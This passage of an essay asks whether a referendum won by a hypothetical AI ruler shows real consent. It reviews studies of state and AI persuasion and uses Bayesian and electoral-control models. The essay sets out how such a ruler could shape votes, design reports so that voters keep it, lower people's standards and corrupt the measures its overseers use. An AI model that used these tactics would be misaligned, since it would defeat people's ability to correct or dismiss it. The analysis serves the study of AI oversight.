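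Students who had used the new books trusted officials more and thought bribery was less common. They rated China as more democratic, but were warier of unrestricted democracy and free markets. The changes were about 10 to 20% of a standard deviation, enough to move an average student from the middle of the range of opinion to between the 54th and 58th percentile. The researchers also estimated persuasion rates, meaning the share of people who adopt a view among those who would not otherwise have held it. The median rate across all the questions was 8%, and the rate was above 20% for more than a quarter of them. The effects were still present when the students answered the questions, about one to four years after leaving school.

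The government didn't get everything it wanted. The new books had no clear effect on how students thought about national or ethnic identity, and concern for the environment moved slightly away from what the government intended, though this could have been chance. Students who had used the books were not significantly more or less politically active, but undergraduates in Beijing had few chances to take part in politics.

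The researchers think it unlikely that the students were repeating what they had learned for an exam, because no exam had asked how much they trusted officials and their answers varied widely. About 65% rated their trust in local government at three or below out of five. Their trust in banks, charities and people in general didn't change, which suggests that the books hadn't simply taught them to give positive answers. These checks don't fully rule out that students answered cautiously, since a textbook can also teach which opinions are safe to express. When the researchers gave a paper version of the survey to 347 students who had ignored the first one, most results pointed the same way, but the result on whether ordinary people can judge their leaders was quite different. The finding that students became warier of democracy is therefore less secure than the finding about trust.

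Some of the change may have come from learning facts. The word "election" appears twice in the old textbooks and 120 times in the new ones, and students who used the new ones knew more about China's village elections. A student who learns that villages elect their heads may reasonably conclude that the country is more democratic than she thought, without wanting anything different.

The study probably understates how much schools can influence students, because both groups had grown up under the same government and taken politics lessons that it controlled. It measures only the added effect of rewriting those lessons. But it also shows how limited a state's influence can be when it controls one subject for three years and sends everyone the same message. An AI tutor that taught every subject would have many more opportunities to influence students.

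### News that few students wanted

China also blocks many foreign news sites. *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2018) examines what happens when people can get past the block. The researchers recruited about 1,800 undergraduates at two Beijing universities in late 2015. Some already had software for avoiding censorship. The researchers gave a random two-thirds of the others free access to a fast, expensive version for 18 months and, with the students' agreement, logged which foreign sites they visited.

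Few of the students used the software to read the news. Only 55% of those who received only access activated it, whereas 86% of those who won a free subscription to a Chinese video site at the same time activated the subscription within a week. Fewer than 5% of the students who actively used the software visited foreign news sites regularly. Fear doesn't seem to explain this, since many students used the software to watch pornography even though they knew researchers were logging their activity. Ignorance doesn't explain it either, because fewer than 1% said they were unaware of the censorship. The researchers think an important reason was that students expected foreign newspapers to tell them little that domestic ones didn't.

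Other students received access along with four months of encouragement. For the first two months, newsletters told them about foreign news outlets, which had almost no effect. The newsletters then included four quizzes that paid $2.50 for a correct answer, which students could find on the front page of the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. Students began to read it and kept reading after the payments stopped. Their reading time rose by an average of 3.4 minutes a week, including students who never activated the software. By comparison, the newspaper's paying subscribers in the United States spent only about 13 minutes a week on its site. When the experiment ended, 23% of the encouraged students paid to renew the software.

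This resembles learning by Elster's test, because the students' new interest outlasted the payments that had prompted it. It also looks like a modest change in what they wanted. They had little interest in foreign news when they had barely tried it, and some came to want it enough to pay for it. Chen and Yang can't rule out that the students had merely formed a habit, but the students also said they now trusted foreign outlets more, which a habit alone wouldn't explain.

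Reading the news changed other attitudes too. By the end, the encouraged students trusted the central government 1.58 points less on a ten-point scale than other students did, and their satisfaction with its handling of the economy was 1.25 points lower. They were also more likely to think that China's political and economic systems needed fundamental change. Across all the questions, the median persuasion rate was about 45%, more than five times the rate for the textbooks. The encouraged students were 13.5 percentage points more likely to plan on applying to graduate school abroad, compared with a base of 21%, but no more likely to protest. If they disliked what they had learned about their government, they mostly planned to leave, which people couldn't do if an AI ruler governed everywhere.

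Some of these students' support for the government had therefore rested on what they did and didn't know, so they had been closer to the second neighbour than to the fourth. It is encouraging that a few months of other information could alter attitudes that years of schooling and censored news had helped to form. But most students didn't seek that information even when access was free and took a minute to set up. If a country guaranteed its people access to news that their AI ruler didn't control, hardly anyone might read it.

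The experiment involved elite students and relied mostly on a single newspaper. By the final survey, 24% of participants had dropped out, though at about the same rate in every group. Uncensored news also did not always make the students more accurate. When the researchers paid students for good forecasts of the Shanghai stock index at the end of 2017, those encouraged to read uncensored news guessed about 3,046, and the others guessed about 300 points higher. The index closed at 3,307, closer to the second group's guess.

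Foreign media can increase support for a regime. Chen and Yang cite a 2009 study by Holger Kern and Jens Hainmueller, who found that East Germans became more supportive of their government when they could watch West German television. The effect of outside information seems to depend on what people use it for.

### Checking whether support is sincere

All these surveys could be misleading if people hide their real opinions. Researchers can use a list experiment to estimate how many people do so without learning what any particular person thinks.

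1. The researchers divide respondents into two groups at random.
2. People in one group read four harmless statements and say how many they agree with, without saying which.
3. People in the other group read the same four statements and a sensitive one, and also give only a number.
4. The researchers subtract the first group's average from the second's. If the averages are 2.1 and 2.4, about 30% of people agree with the sensitive statement.
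5. They ask the first group the sensitive question directly. If many more people support the ruler when asked directly than the list suggests, some of that support is false.

At the start of their study, Chen and Yang used a list experiment to test whether students were hiding their views on the statement "I completely trust the central government of China." The list experiment estimated that 69.7% of students didn't completely trust the government, and 68.9% said so when asked directly. The researchers conclude that students were hiding very little, which makes the other survey results more believable.

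The check is imprecise, though. The reported p-value for the difference between the two figures, 0.841, implies a margin of error of about eight points either way, so some students could have been hiding distrust. Students could also reject the statement without much risk, since someone who mostly trusts the government still doesn't "completely" trust it. People might be more careful about saying they wanted the government gone, and those elsewhere might be less candid than students at a university known for its liberal views.

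A list experiment run alongside the referendum on the AI ruler could help estimate how many voters were hiding their opposition, like the third neighbour. As with the ballot, it would work only if people trusted its secrecy. It would not help with the fourth neighbour, whose support is sincere.

### Out-arguing the experts

Experiments on AI persuasion have clearer designs than studies of regimes because researchers can assign participants at random, but they cover much shorter periods. In one of the largest, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 19 language models argued about 707 political issues with a total of 76,977 participants. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its effect by up to 51%, and instructing it to use a better strategy raised it by up to 27%. If an ordinary model moved people by 10 points, the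 best training would have raised that to about 15. Tailoring messages to each person or using a larger model mattered less.

The models persuaded mostly by supplying a lot of information quickly, which is some evidence against the idea that an AI ruler's main advantage would be its detailed knowledge of each of its subjects. The researchers checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

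*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI systems with skilled humans, a higher standard than an ordinary chatbot. The preprint, from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, covers four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system, and rated it again. They weren't told which they were talking to. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics, and the researchers measured each persuader's effect against that group.

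| Persuader | Preparation | Average shift, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary volunteers | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | About 8 hours of paid research, plus practice | 8.3 |
| Most of the same debaters after coaching | A further 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
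| AI systems | Instructions to persuade by providing information | About 13 to 14 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues themselves and could win a bonus of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI system that had beaten them and could see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. None of the 275 humans in the first two experiments did better than the AI systems by more than chance would explain. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48% ended up supporting it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group.

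The AI systems seem to have won mainly by saying more. They wrote an average of 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI systems write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, the systems did no better than the coached debaters. An unrestricted AI system made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and a restricted one made about 12. The number of such claims predicted how much people's views changed, whether the persuader was a human or an AI.

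Inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up. This weakens the hope that a ruler would find it easier to persuade people of truths than of falsehoods. It doesn't refute it, because participants had only a few minutes with one partner, and people may take longer to come around to the truth. But if people can't spot falsehoods during a conversation, they depend on somebody else to correct the system afterwards.

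The fourth experiment tested whether persuasion would also get people to act. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The AI system increased donations by about 21 pence per person and the canvassers by about 7 pence. The money was real, but the amounts were small, and people may give a little more of a bonus they have just received without changing their minds about anything important.

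### What was left ten months later

In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again. From the first three experiments, 2,782 people answered, five to ten months after talking to their persuaders. The AI systems' effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. When participants in the charity experiment received another £1 bonus, the researchers could no longer detect any effect on how much they gave, whether they had talked to an AI or a human.

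People had mostly drifted back to their earlier opinions, so a 14-minute conversation doesn't have much lasting effect on what they want. A shift of 1.9 points on a scale of agreement also doesn't mean that 1.9% of people would vote differently, since most might move a little without changing sides. Many of the original participants didn't reply to the follow-up, and the researchers hadn't published a plan for it beforehand, though they had for the main experiments. But they found no sign that unequal dropout explained the AI systems' remaining advantage.

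But it is surprising that a single short conversation with a stranger had any measurable effect after so long, and a ruler could talk to people every day. If each conversation had a lasting effect of 1.9 points and the effects added up, ten conversations would move someone by 19 points. The total could be smaller if people heard the same arguments again or grew tired of them, or larger if each conversation made people more open to the next. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations as a question for future work.

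Persuaders also have to reach people and hold their attention, which the researchers did by paying them. Political campaigns usually can't get voters to read arguments for 14 minutes. An AI ruler could do so more easily, because people would have to talk to it to renew a passport or see a doctor. Labelling its messages as AI-generated might not help much, since earlier research cited in the preprint found that such labels didn't make messages less persuasive.

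### Moving voters

People may change their minds more easily about a policy proposal than about a choice of leader, since they often have a party they have supported for years. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk to an AI system that argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 United States presidential election or the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The effects on candidate preference were larger than researchers typically find for video advertisements.

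Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that the AI systems also moved Kamala Harris's supporters towards Donald Trump when they argued for him, and his supporters towards her when they argued for her. According to a summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, the conversations lasted only three to five rounds, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later. The two trials followed up at different times and used different questions, so their figures can't be combined to trace how the effects fade over time, but in both trials the effects shrank considerably within months.

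These trials measured which candidate people said they preferred and how they intended to vote, not how they voted. The participants knew that the AI system would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) notes that the effects might not carry over to real campaigns. The effects could be smaller there because voters hear from both sides and can stop listening, or larger if people didn't know that anyone was trying to persuade them.

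In their commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn that a model may have more accurate information about one side than the other, and so may spread more errors for one side even when instructed to be truthful. An AI ruler could unintentionally tilt a referendum on its own future in this way, because it had better information about its own record than about what human government would now be like.

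### Conversations outside the laboratory

Trials show what AI systems can do when researchers tell them to persuade, but people also change their minds in conversations they start for other reasons. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from a single week in December 2025, using an automated method that protects users' privacy. The study looked for conversations that might lead users to a distorted picture of reality, and for circumstances that might make this worse, such as users being vulnerable or treating the system as an authority.

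About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, and about one in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality. But the researchers point out that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 300,000 would be with severely vulnerable users and 76,000 would have severe potential for distortion. The rates varied by subject, and software development, which made up about 40% of conversations, carried very little risk.

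These figures describe what a conversation could do to someone, and the researchers found fewer conversations in which it seemed to have happened. They also saw only the conversations, not the rest of people's lives. A woman who asks an AI system whether to leave her husband and takes its advice might have taken the same advice from her sister. To know whether her judgement had weakened, the researchers would need to follow her over time and compare her with someone similar who hadn't used the system. The study therefore gives a rough idea of how often people have conversations that could weaken their grasp of the facts or their judgement, but it doesn't measure whether what they want changes.

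### What nobody has measured

Studies of regimes cover long periods but leave the causes unclear, while studies of AI systems identify causes more clearly but cover short periods. No study has yet followed people who talked to the same persuasive system every week for several years, and life under an AI ruler would involve at least that much contact. The research also hasn't examined the want that matters most for a consent-based check, which is wanting to be able to dismiss the government. People in the AI trials discussed a policy or a candidate, and nobody tried to make them indifferent to having that power. The desire for it may be harder to change than an opinion on a policy, since values tend to persist, or easier, because most people rarely think about it.

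These results don't show that a ruler could reshape what a whole population wants over decades. The largest AI effects were found among paid participants, on single issues, with no one arguing the other side, and mostly faded. The textbook effects lasted longer but were modest, and East Germany's government fell even though it had decades to win people over.

The results don't set an upper limit either. The AI systems in these trials could only talk to people, whereas an AI ruler would also govern them. The systems won mainly by producing more claims than a human can, and a more capable system might find methods that no one has thought of testing. Any estimate of an AI ruler's power, whether higher or lower than these results, therefore goes well beyond what researchers have observed, and the trials offer little guidance on how far to go.

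An experiment that settled the question would be unethical, because it would have to expose people to decades of the influence being studied. Researchers might still learn a good deal if governments introduced AI systems in stages, as China did with its textbooks. If a country gave AI tutors to schools in some regions several years before others, researchers could compare children who differed in little else. They would have to record what families wanted before the tutors arrived, and keep the surveys independent of whoever ran the tutors. It would also help if some schools later stopped using the tutors for a year or two, to show whether the children's old wants came back. The comparison would be possible only while some regions were still waiting, because afterwards nobody would be left who had grown up without the tutors.

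## What does a vote to keep the ruler prove if the ruler can shape votes?

Without such an experiment, nobody knows how far an AI ruler could change what people want. People living under one would still have to decide what to make of a referendum it won with 92% of the vote. Simple models can show how much they could learn from the result, and how much the referendum would discipline the ruler, depending on the ruler's influence over the vote. Most of the numbers in this section are invented to illustrate the reasoning, not to estimate how any real ruler would behave.

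### A thousand referendums

Imagine 1,000 countries, each with its own AI ruler. Half of the rulers are good and half are bad, judged by a standard the rulers can't alter, such as how long people live. Each country holds a referendum on whether to keep its ruler. Voters keep a good ruler 90% of the time and a bad one 30% of the time.

That leaves 450 good rulers and 150 bad ones in office, so a ruler that wins its vote has a 75% chance of being good, up from 50% before the vote. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of this evidence. It is the probability of an observation if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Here it is 90% divided by 30%, or three, so winning the vote raises the odds that the ruler is good from even to three to one.

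Now suppose that bad rulers can shape votes, and that 80% of those that would have lost now win. That adds 280 of the 350 losing bad rulers to the winners, who now include 450 good rulers and 430 bad ones. A winner therefore has a 51% chance of being good. The likelihood ratio has fallen to about 1.05, so the country learns almost nothing from the vote.

Good rulers might shape votes too, perhaps because they expect a bad ruler to replace them. If they also reverse 80% of their defeats, a ruler who wins the vote has a 53% chance of being good.

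| Who shapes votes | Kept: good / bad | Chance that a kept ruler is good | Dismissed: good / bad | Chance that a dismissed ruler is bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 450 / 150 | 75% | 50 / 350 | 87.5% |
| Only bad rulers | 450 / 430 | 51% | 50 / 70 | 58% |
| Good and bad rulers alike | 490 / 430 | 53% | 10 / 70 | 87.5% |

When good and bad rulers shape votes equally well, a dismissal is as informative as it was before anyone interfered. Shaping prevents four-fifths of the dismissals of each kind of ruler, so the number of countries that dismiss their rulers falls from 400 to 80 out of 1,000, but bad rulers still outnumber good ones among the dismissed by seven to one. Acceptance loses nearly all its value as evidence because both kinds of ruler now win almost every time.

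Dismissal is weaker evidence that a ruler was bad when only bad rulers shape votes. Bad rulers then avoid most of the defeats they deserve, while good rulers still lose through bad luck, so a dismissed ruler is only slightly more likely to be bad than good.

The 80% success rate is a share of referendums, not of voters, so it is less far beyond the findings of persuasion experiments than it may sound. A ruler can reverse a close vote by changing few minds. Even a weaker power to shape votes would make a win weaker evidence that the ruler is good. If bad rulers reversed half of their defeats, a winner would have a 58% chance of being good, and if they reversed a fifth, 67%.

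People would also be unsure whether their ruler had this power. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance that bad rulers can reverse 80% of their defeats and a 50% chance that they can't shape votes at all. If the ruler then wins, there is a 61% chance that the ruler is good. So the possibility of shaping weakens the evidence even if the ruler has never tried it, as with the surgeon's unused drug. Strong evidence that the ruler could not shape votes would bring the chance back to 75%.

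### Ten votes and large majorities

A defender of the ruler might cite its ten referendum wins. If nobody shaped votes and each result were independent evidence, each win would triple the odds, and ten wins would make them about 59,000 to one.

But the results have to be independent, and votes that share a cause are not. If ten neighbours say a bridge is safe because they all read the same notice, together they have given one piece of evidence. If a bad ruler changed what people wanted before the first referendum, and the change lasted, the same wants would produce all the later results. If everything that decided the first vote also decided the other nine, the chance that the ruler is good would be 51% after ten wins, the same as after one.

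A perfect record could count against a ruler. Suppose good and bad rulers are equally common. Good ones win each vote 90% of the time, sometimes losing through bad luck, while 80% of bad ones have permanently secured their support and the rest lose at least one of ten votes. Only about 35% of good rulers would win all ten, so a ruler with that record would have a 30% chance of being good. This result is sensitive to the assumed numbers, and the chance would be 53% if good rulers won each vote 99% of the time. Still, if a ruler never loses support after a bad year, people have some reason to wonder why.

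It is also unclear whether a 92% vote to keep the ruler is better evidence than a 55% vote. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models an elite that needs the support of half the public for its preferred policy and can pay to change people's opinions. Small changes cost little, but the cost rises faster than the size of the change. When there are no future votes to consider, the elite moves opinion just far enough to win, or leaves it alone if winning would cost too much. For example, suppose winning is worth 100 to a ruler, and moving opinion by some number of percentage points costs the square of that number. The ruler would move opinion by at most ten points. It would win with exactly half the vote if its natural support were between 40% and 50%, and accept defeat if its support were lower.

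Such a ruler would win narrowly, so a 92% result would suggest real satisfaction or unplanned adaptation. But Kunievsky also considers two opposed elites that take turns in power. Each has a reason to push opinion further from the middle, to make the shift harder for its rival to reverse. An AI ruler that expected a later campaign to dismiss it would have a similar reason to build a large majority. Nobody knows how often good and bad rulers win by that much, so the size of the majority doesn't help people judge the ruler.

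### Changing beliefs and lowering standards

So far the model treats the neighbour who believes false figures about foreign hospitals the same as the one who no longer minds having no human to argue with. But a ruler has different ways of changing beliefs and changing wants. To change someone's beliefs it has to use evidence, and a sensible person takes the source of that evidence into account.

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) calculates how much a persuader can influence a perfectly rational person. In its example, a judge thinks that 30% of defendants are guilty, and convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. He chooses how to investigate, including which tests to order and which witnesses to call, but must by law report the full result honestly.

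If the prosecutor orders an investigation that always reveals the truth, the judge convicts 30% of defendants. His best choice is an investigation that implicates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, 30 guilty and 30 innocent people then look guilty. The judge knows how he designed the investigation, but half of those who look guilty are guilty, which meets her standard, so she still convicts all 60.

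A ruler that designs the reports on its own performance is in the same position as the prosecutor. Suppose voters think there is a 30% chance that it is governing well, and will keep it if its reports raise their estimate to at least 50%. It can design reports that lead them to keep it 60% of the time without publishing anything false.

Write p for the voters' initial belief and t for the standard they require. Across all the reports they might receive, their average belief must still be p, because a report that makes them more confident has to be balanced by others that make them less so. The ruler does best when every unfavourable report takes their belief down to zero and every favourable one brings it exactly to t. If a share q of reports is favourable, then

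q × t + (1 − q) × 0 = p, so q = p / t.

If p is 30% and the standard t is 50%, then q, the chance that people keep the ruler, is 60%. The ruler can't raise q by designing better reports, but q rises if the standard falls. At a standard of 40%, people keep the ruler 75% of the time, and at 30% they always keep it, even if it publishes nothing.

A standard of 50% suits someone who thinks that dismissing a good ruler is as bad as keeping a bad one. If she comes to think it is one and a half times as bad, her standard falls to 40%, and at two and a third times as bad it falls to 30%. A ruler could lower people's standards by making them more attached to it or less bothered by bad government. It could also do so without changing what they want, by making its removal more disruptive. Kamenica and Gentzkow's model excludes all of this because the persuader can't affect what the other person gains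 or loses. The figures for lower standards come from applying their method again after a change that the model doesn't allow.

Better information protects voters from the effects of some falls in their standards. If an outside auditor could tell for certain whether the ruler was governing well, voters with standards of 50, 40 and 30% would all act alike. They would keep it in the 30 cases out of 100 where it was governing well and dismiss it in the other 70. The audit would make no difference to someone whose standard had fallen to zero, because she would keep the ruler even if she knew it was governing badly. The fourth neighbour's vote is like this if having no human to argue with counts as bad government, since she knows she has none and no longer objects.

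The model also shows that a check on the ruler can appear to work while doing very little. Voters dismiss the ruler only when they are certain it deserves dismissal, so nobody could point to an unjust dismissal. Yet they make the right decision in only 70 cases out of 100, the same as if they ignored the reports and always dismissed the ruler.

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that both sides start with the same belief, that the judge calculates probabilities perfectly, and that she rules for the prosecutor when the evidence exactly meets her standard. They prove that a persuader who could hide or distort results would gain no more against such a judge, so 60% is a ceiling. The ceiling might not hold for real voters, since participants in the trials of AI persuasion could hardly tell when a system was making things up.

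Voters with some information of their own would be harder to steer. A favourable report only just persuades them to keep the ruler, so even a little independent evidence, such as a friend's experience in court, might change their votes. The ruler would have to allow for this.

A ruler that talks to people separately has a further advantage. *Social Media and Democracy* (2022) contrasts public persuasion, where everyone reads the same newspaper, with private persuasion, where each voter gets a different message. *Persuading Voters in District-based Elections* (2020) gives an example with seven voters in which private messages guarantee a candidate's victory, while public ones give the candidate no chance.

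A ruler needs to persuade only a majority. Suppose each of three voters starts out believing there is a 30% chance that a term of office is good, and votes to keep the ruler if a report raises that to at least 50%. Out of 100 terms, 30 are good. Each voter can receive favourable reports in all of those and in 30 of the 70 bad terms before she stops trusting them. The ruler therefore has 90 favourable reports to spread over the bad terms. It needs two to win a vote, so it wins in 45 bad terms as well as the 30 good ones, or 75% of the time. With thousands of voters, its success rate approaches 90%. This works only if voters don't compare reports. In each of those 45 bad terms, one voter would have received an unfavourable report, and if she told the others, the scheme would start to fail.

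### How a vote can make a ruler work

A referendum that is nearly useless as evidence could still make a ruler govern better, if fear of losing made the ruler work harder. John Ferejohn's 1986 paper *Incumbent performance and electoral control* isolates this effect by assuming that all politicians have the same abilities and the same selfish aims. Voters therefore have nothing to learn about who is good, and need only give whoever is in office a reason to make an effort.

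Each term goes as follows.

1. The ruler sees how favourable conditions are. Call this θ, a number between 0 and 1.
2. It chooses how much effort to make. Call this a. Effort costs it something.
3. Voters see the result, a × θ, but can't tell how much of it came from effort and how much from luck.
4. They keep the ruler if the result reaches a cutoff, K, and replace it if not.

The ruler needs an effort of K/θ to reach the cutoff. It will never do more, because extra effort has no further benefit. If it values avoiding that effort more than staying in office, it makes no effort and accepts defeat.

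Suppose staying in office is worth 10 units of effort to the ruler and every value of θ is equally likely. (In the full model, the value of staying depends on how strict voters will be later, but here it is fixed.) If voters demand a result of 5, the ruler tries whenever θ is at least 0.5, which is half the time, and the average result is 2.5. If they demand 8, it tries only 20% of the time and the average drops to 1.6. If they demand 2, it tries 80% of the time, but the average is again 1.6, so voters do best by asking for a moderate amount.

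Voters can ask for more if the ruler values its position more. If the ruler values its position at 20, the best cutoff is 10 and the average result is 5. If the value is zero, because the system doesn't care whether it stays in office, no cutoff has any effect.

Ferejohn concluded that voters should keep the same cutoff in every term. Gieczewski and Li (2023), in *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, found a mistake in his derivation. Voters do better if they start strict and become more lenient, because the prospect of easier terms later makes the ruler work harder now. In an example with the same simple assumptions about luck and effort, the ruler's chance of keeping its job rises from 50% in the first term to 62% in the second, and eventually to about 68%. So growing support for an AI ruler over thirty years would not by itself show that anything had gone wrong, because voters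 who were using their power well might also become more lenient.

Gieczewski and Li note that voters in Ferejohn's model lose nothing by dismissing a ruler who falls short, because the replacement is just as good. In a country where hardly anyone has run a ministry for decades, voters would lose a great deal by dismissing an AI ruler, so it could expect them to keep it even if it fell short. Ferejohn also found that voters have less control when a party that loses office is likely to return. The threat of dismissal might have little effect on an AI ruler that expected people to ask for it back after a year of failing hospitals.

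### When lowering the cutoff is cheaper

In Ferejohn's model the ruler can't change the cutoff, K. Suppose it could lower K by one point for each unit of effort in the earlier example, where staying in office is worth 10 and K is 5. When θ is 0.5, each point of performance takes two units of effort, so reaching the cutoff takes 10 units, but lowering it to zero takes only 5. Even in the best conditions, a point of performance takes at least one unit, so the ruler never has a reason to perform. Voters then always keep the ruler and get nothing, whereas with K fixed at 5 they kept it half the time and got an average result of 2.5.

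Lowering the cutoff would probably become harder the further it went. Suppose that lowering it by some number of points takes effort equal to half the square of that number. In the best conditions, with θ at 1, the ruler lowers the cutoff by one point and delivers four. With θ at 0.5, it lowers the cutoff by two points and delivers three. The ruler relies more on shaping in hard times because good results take more effort then, so the cutoff drops most when people are getting the least.

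Whether shaping people's standards is worthwhile for the ruler also depends on how long the effect lasts. Suppose that lowering the cutoff by a point takes 10 units of effort but saves two every term. If the change is permanent, the ruler recovers that effort after five terms, so a ruler that expects to govern for a century would find it worthwhile. If people's standards return to normal within a term, it would be a waste. The evidence on duration is mixed. The effects of talking to an AI system mostly faded within months, while those of life in East Germany lasted for decades.

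Making office more valuable might not help once the ruler can shape votes. A ruler that values its position at 20 will make twice the effort to keep it, but it will put that effort into whichever method is easier.

Human politicians may already do something similar. Grillo and Prato (2021), in *Reference Points and Democratic Backsliding*, ask why voters who value democratic norms don't punish leaders who break them. In their model, voters judge a leader against what they expected of him. If he breaks a norm early on, they expect worse to follow, and if he then goes no further, he can end up more popular than before. This works only if voters are quite unsure what he really wants. An AI ruler whose aims nobody understood would meet that condition better than most politicians. It could try the same thing by closing an appeals office and later reopening half of it.

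Even if the ruler does nothing to shape their votes, Ferejohn's voters can lose control of the ruler if each votes on what they personally receive. Suppose there are three voters and the ruler needs two of them. It will satisfy the two who ask for least. The third can get back in by asking for slightly less than one of the others, who then has to lower her own demand, and so on until everyone is asking for nothing. Ferejohn thinks voters can avoid this by judging the ruler on a shared measure of how the whole country is doing. An AI ruler could tailor its services to each household much more precisely than any human government, so its subjects would especially need such a measure, compiled by someone other than the ruler.

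### Checks that fail together

Rost doubts that people could protect a shared measure from the ruler's influence. A system far more capable than its overseers could predict which measures they would use and influence those measures. It might also be the only one able to tell whether a measure still reflected what people cared about. If waiting times fell because the ruler had persuaded people not to seek treatment, the overseers would notice only if they understood its health policy nearly as well as it did. People would need the same understanding to choose better measures.

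This is part of a framework for judging any proposal to give an AI system a role in government. Rost sets out six conditions:

- legitimacy, which includes whether citizens can follow the reasons for decisions
- accountability
- corrigibility, meaning that people can correct the system or shut it down
- non-domination, in Pettit's sense
- subsidiarity, meaning that the system has power only where lower levels of government can't do the job
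- resilience, meaning that government survives if the system fails

He applies them to a superintelligent system with a limited mandate, which humans can override and must regularly reauthorise. This is far more cautious than giving an AI ruler final power, but he finds that it still fails four of the six because of the gap in ability. Better institutions might solve the problems of subsidiarity and resilience, but he thinks legitimacy and non-domination would need new political theory. He classes the failures of accountability and corrigibility as dependent on technical progress.

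His comparison with central banks explains why several checks might protect us little better than one. A central bank may be hard to understand, but legislators can question its governor, see whether inflation is on target and appoint someone else. If one of these checks is weak, the others still work. With a far more capable system, all of them depend on whether the overseers can judge its performance for themselves. If they can't, they won't understand its reasons or know whether its answers are good or when to replace it.

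Suppose each of three checks misses a bad ruler 20% of the time. If they fail independently, all three miss it in 0.8% of cases. If they fail together because the overseers lack the skill to judge the ruler, all three miss it in 20% of cases, which is no better than one check. A referendum has the same problem, because voters rely on auditors, journalists and legislators to tell them how the ruler is doing.

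One objection is that Rost took his conditions from democratic theory, which assumes that citizens can understand their rulers, so a system defined as beyond their understanding was bound to fail. Rost replies that the framework gives varied results for existing institutions. For example, central banks do fairly well on accountability, while an algorithm used in criminal sentencing does badly on legitimacy. This shows that the framework can tell institutions apart, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because none of those institutions is beyond citizens' understanding.

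Rost also considers only a single system, and accepts that several systems with different aims might check one another. Some measures don't take great intelligence to read. Parents know whether their children are alive, and a laboratory can test tap water without understanding the ruler's water policy. Rost suggests limiting such a system to areas where people can judge it by results. But people can know a result without knowing whether another government would have done better. Counting child deaths is also much easier than deciding whether a planning decision was fair, so a ruler that wanted to lower people's standards could start with their standards of fairness.

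## When is it fair to discount what people say they want?

Discounting a want means giving it less weight than usual. The earlier arguments give several reasons to discount the 92% vote, but the voters could fairly resent being told that their votes mean less than they thought. A critic might doubt that the vote shows the ruler governs well, or deny that it should decide whether the ruler stays.

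Suppose a patient who has limped for ten years says that her knee is fine. People get used to pain, so her doctor may order an X-ray anyway, but he may not operate on the knee against her will. He discounts her report as evidence but still treats her decision as final. Several objections to discounting what people say they want are strong against a critic who wants to overrule voters, but much weaker against one who only wants to investigate further.

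### Sensible adaptation

Getting used to something is often the sensible response to it. A footballer who has to stop playing because of bad knees and comes to love chess isn't fooling himself, and doubting his enthusiasm wouldn't help him. The philosopher Donald Bruckner defends many such adaptive preferences. He thinks they can be fully rational and worth pursuing, and that the person's own appraisal is what separates good ones from bad ones. In *Colburn on Covert Influences* (2011), he also denies that Colburn has found anything wrong with wants that come from hidden influences. The cause of a want is distinct from its justification, and a person may keep a want for a different reason than she formed it. A woman who joins a choir because of a poster she barely noticed may stay because she loves singing, so learning about the poster gives her no reason to leave.

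The fourth neighbour no longer minds having no human to argue with about a planning decision. Bruckner would ask her to reflect both on what she wants and on how she came to want it, and she could do this easily. She might say that arguing with officials used to ruin her week, that she usually lost, and that she is glad to have stopped caring.

One reply is that some adaptation does involve bad reasoning. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* describes an error in which people change the meaning of the reasons behind their new preference. Suppose the neighbour used to say she wanted a say in planning, by which she meant being able to get a decision changed. Now she says she has a say because the ruler sends her a questionnaire. Her reason sounds the same, but she can no longer get a decision changed. She might endorse her preference on reflection without noticing the change in meaning.

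A more general reply is that a preference can be rational and still be discounted for a limited purpose. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015) distinguishes two meanings of the term. A preference may be a poor guide to what is good for the person who has it, usually because she formed it irrationally. Or it may be a poor guide to what people are entitled to, even if she is entirely rational. If a kidnap victim has grown fond of her captor, her preference is unreliable in both ways. Elster's fox would be better off wanting the grapes and getting them, but nobody owes him grapes. A hungry widow in Singur may have put her children's meals before her own because she cared more about them, or because she expected them to support her in old age. That was a reasonable choice in her circumstances, but it gave the government no reason to send its doctors to widowers instead of widows.

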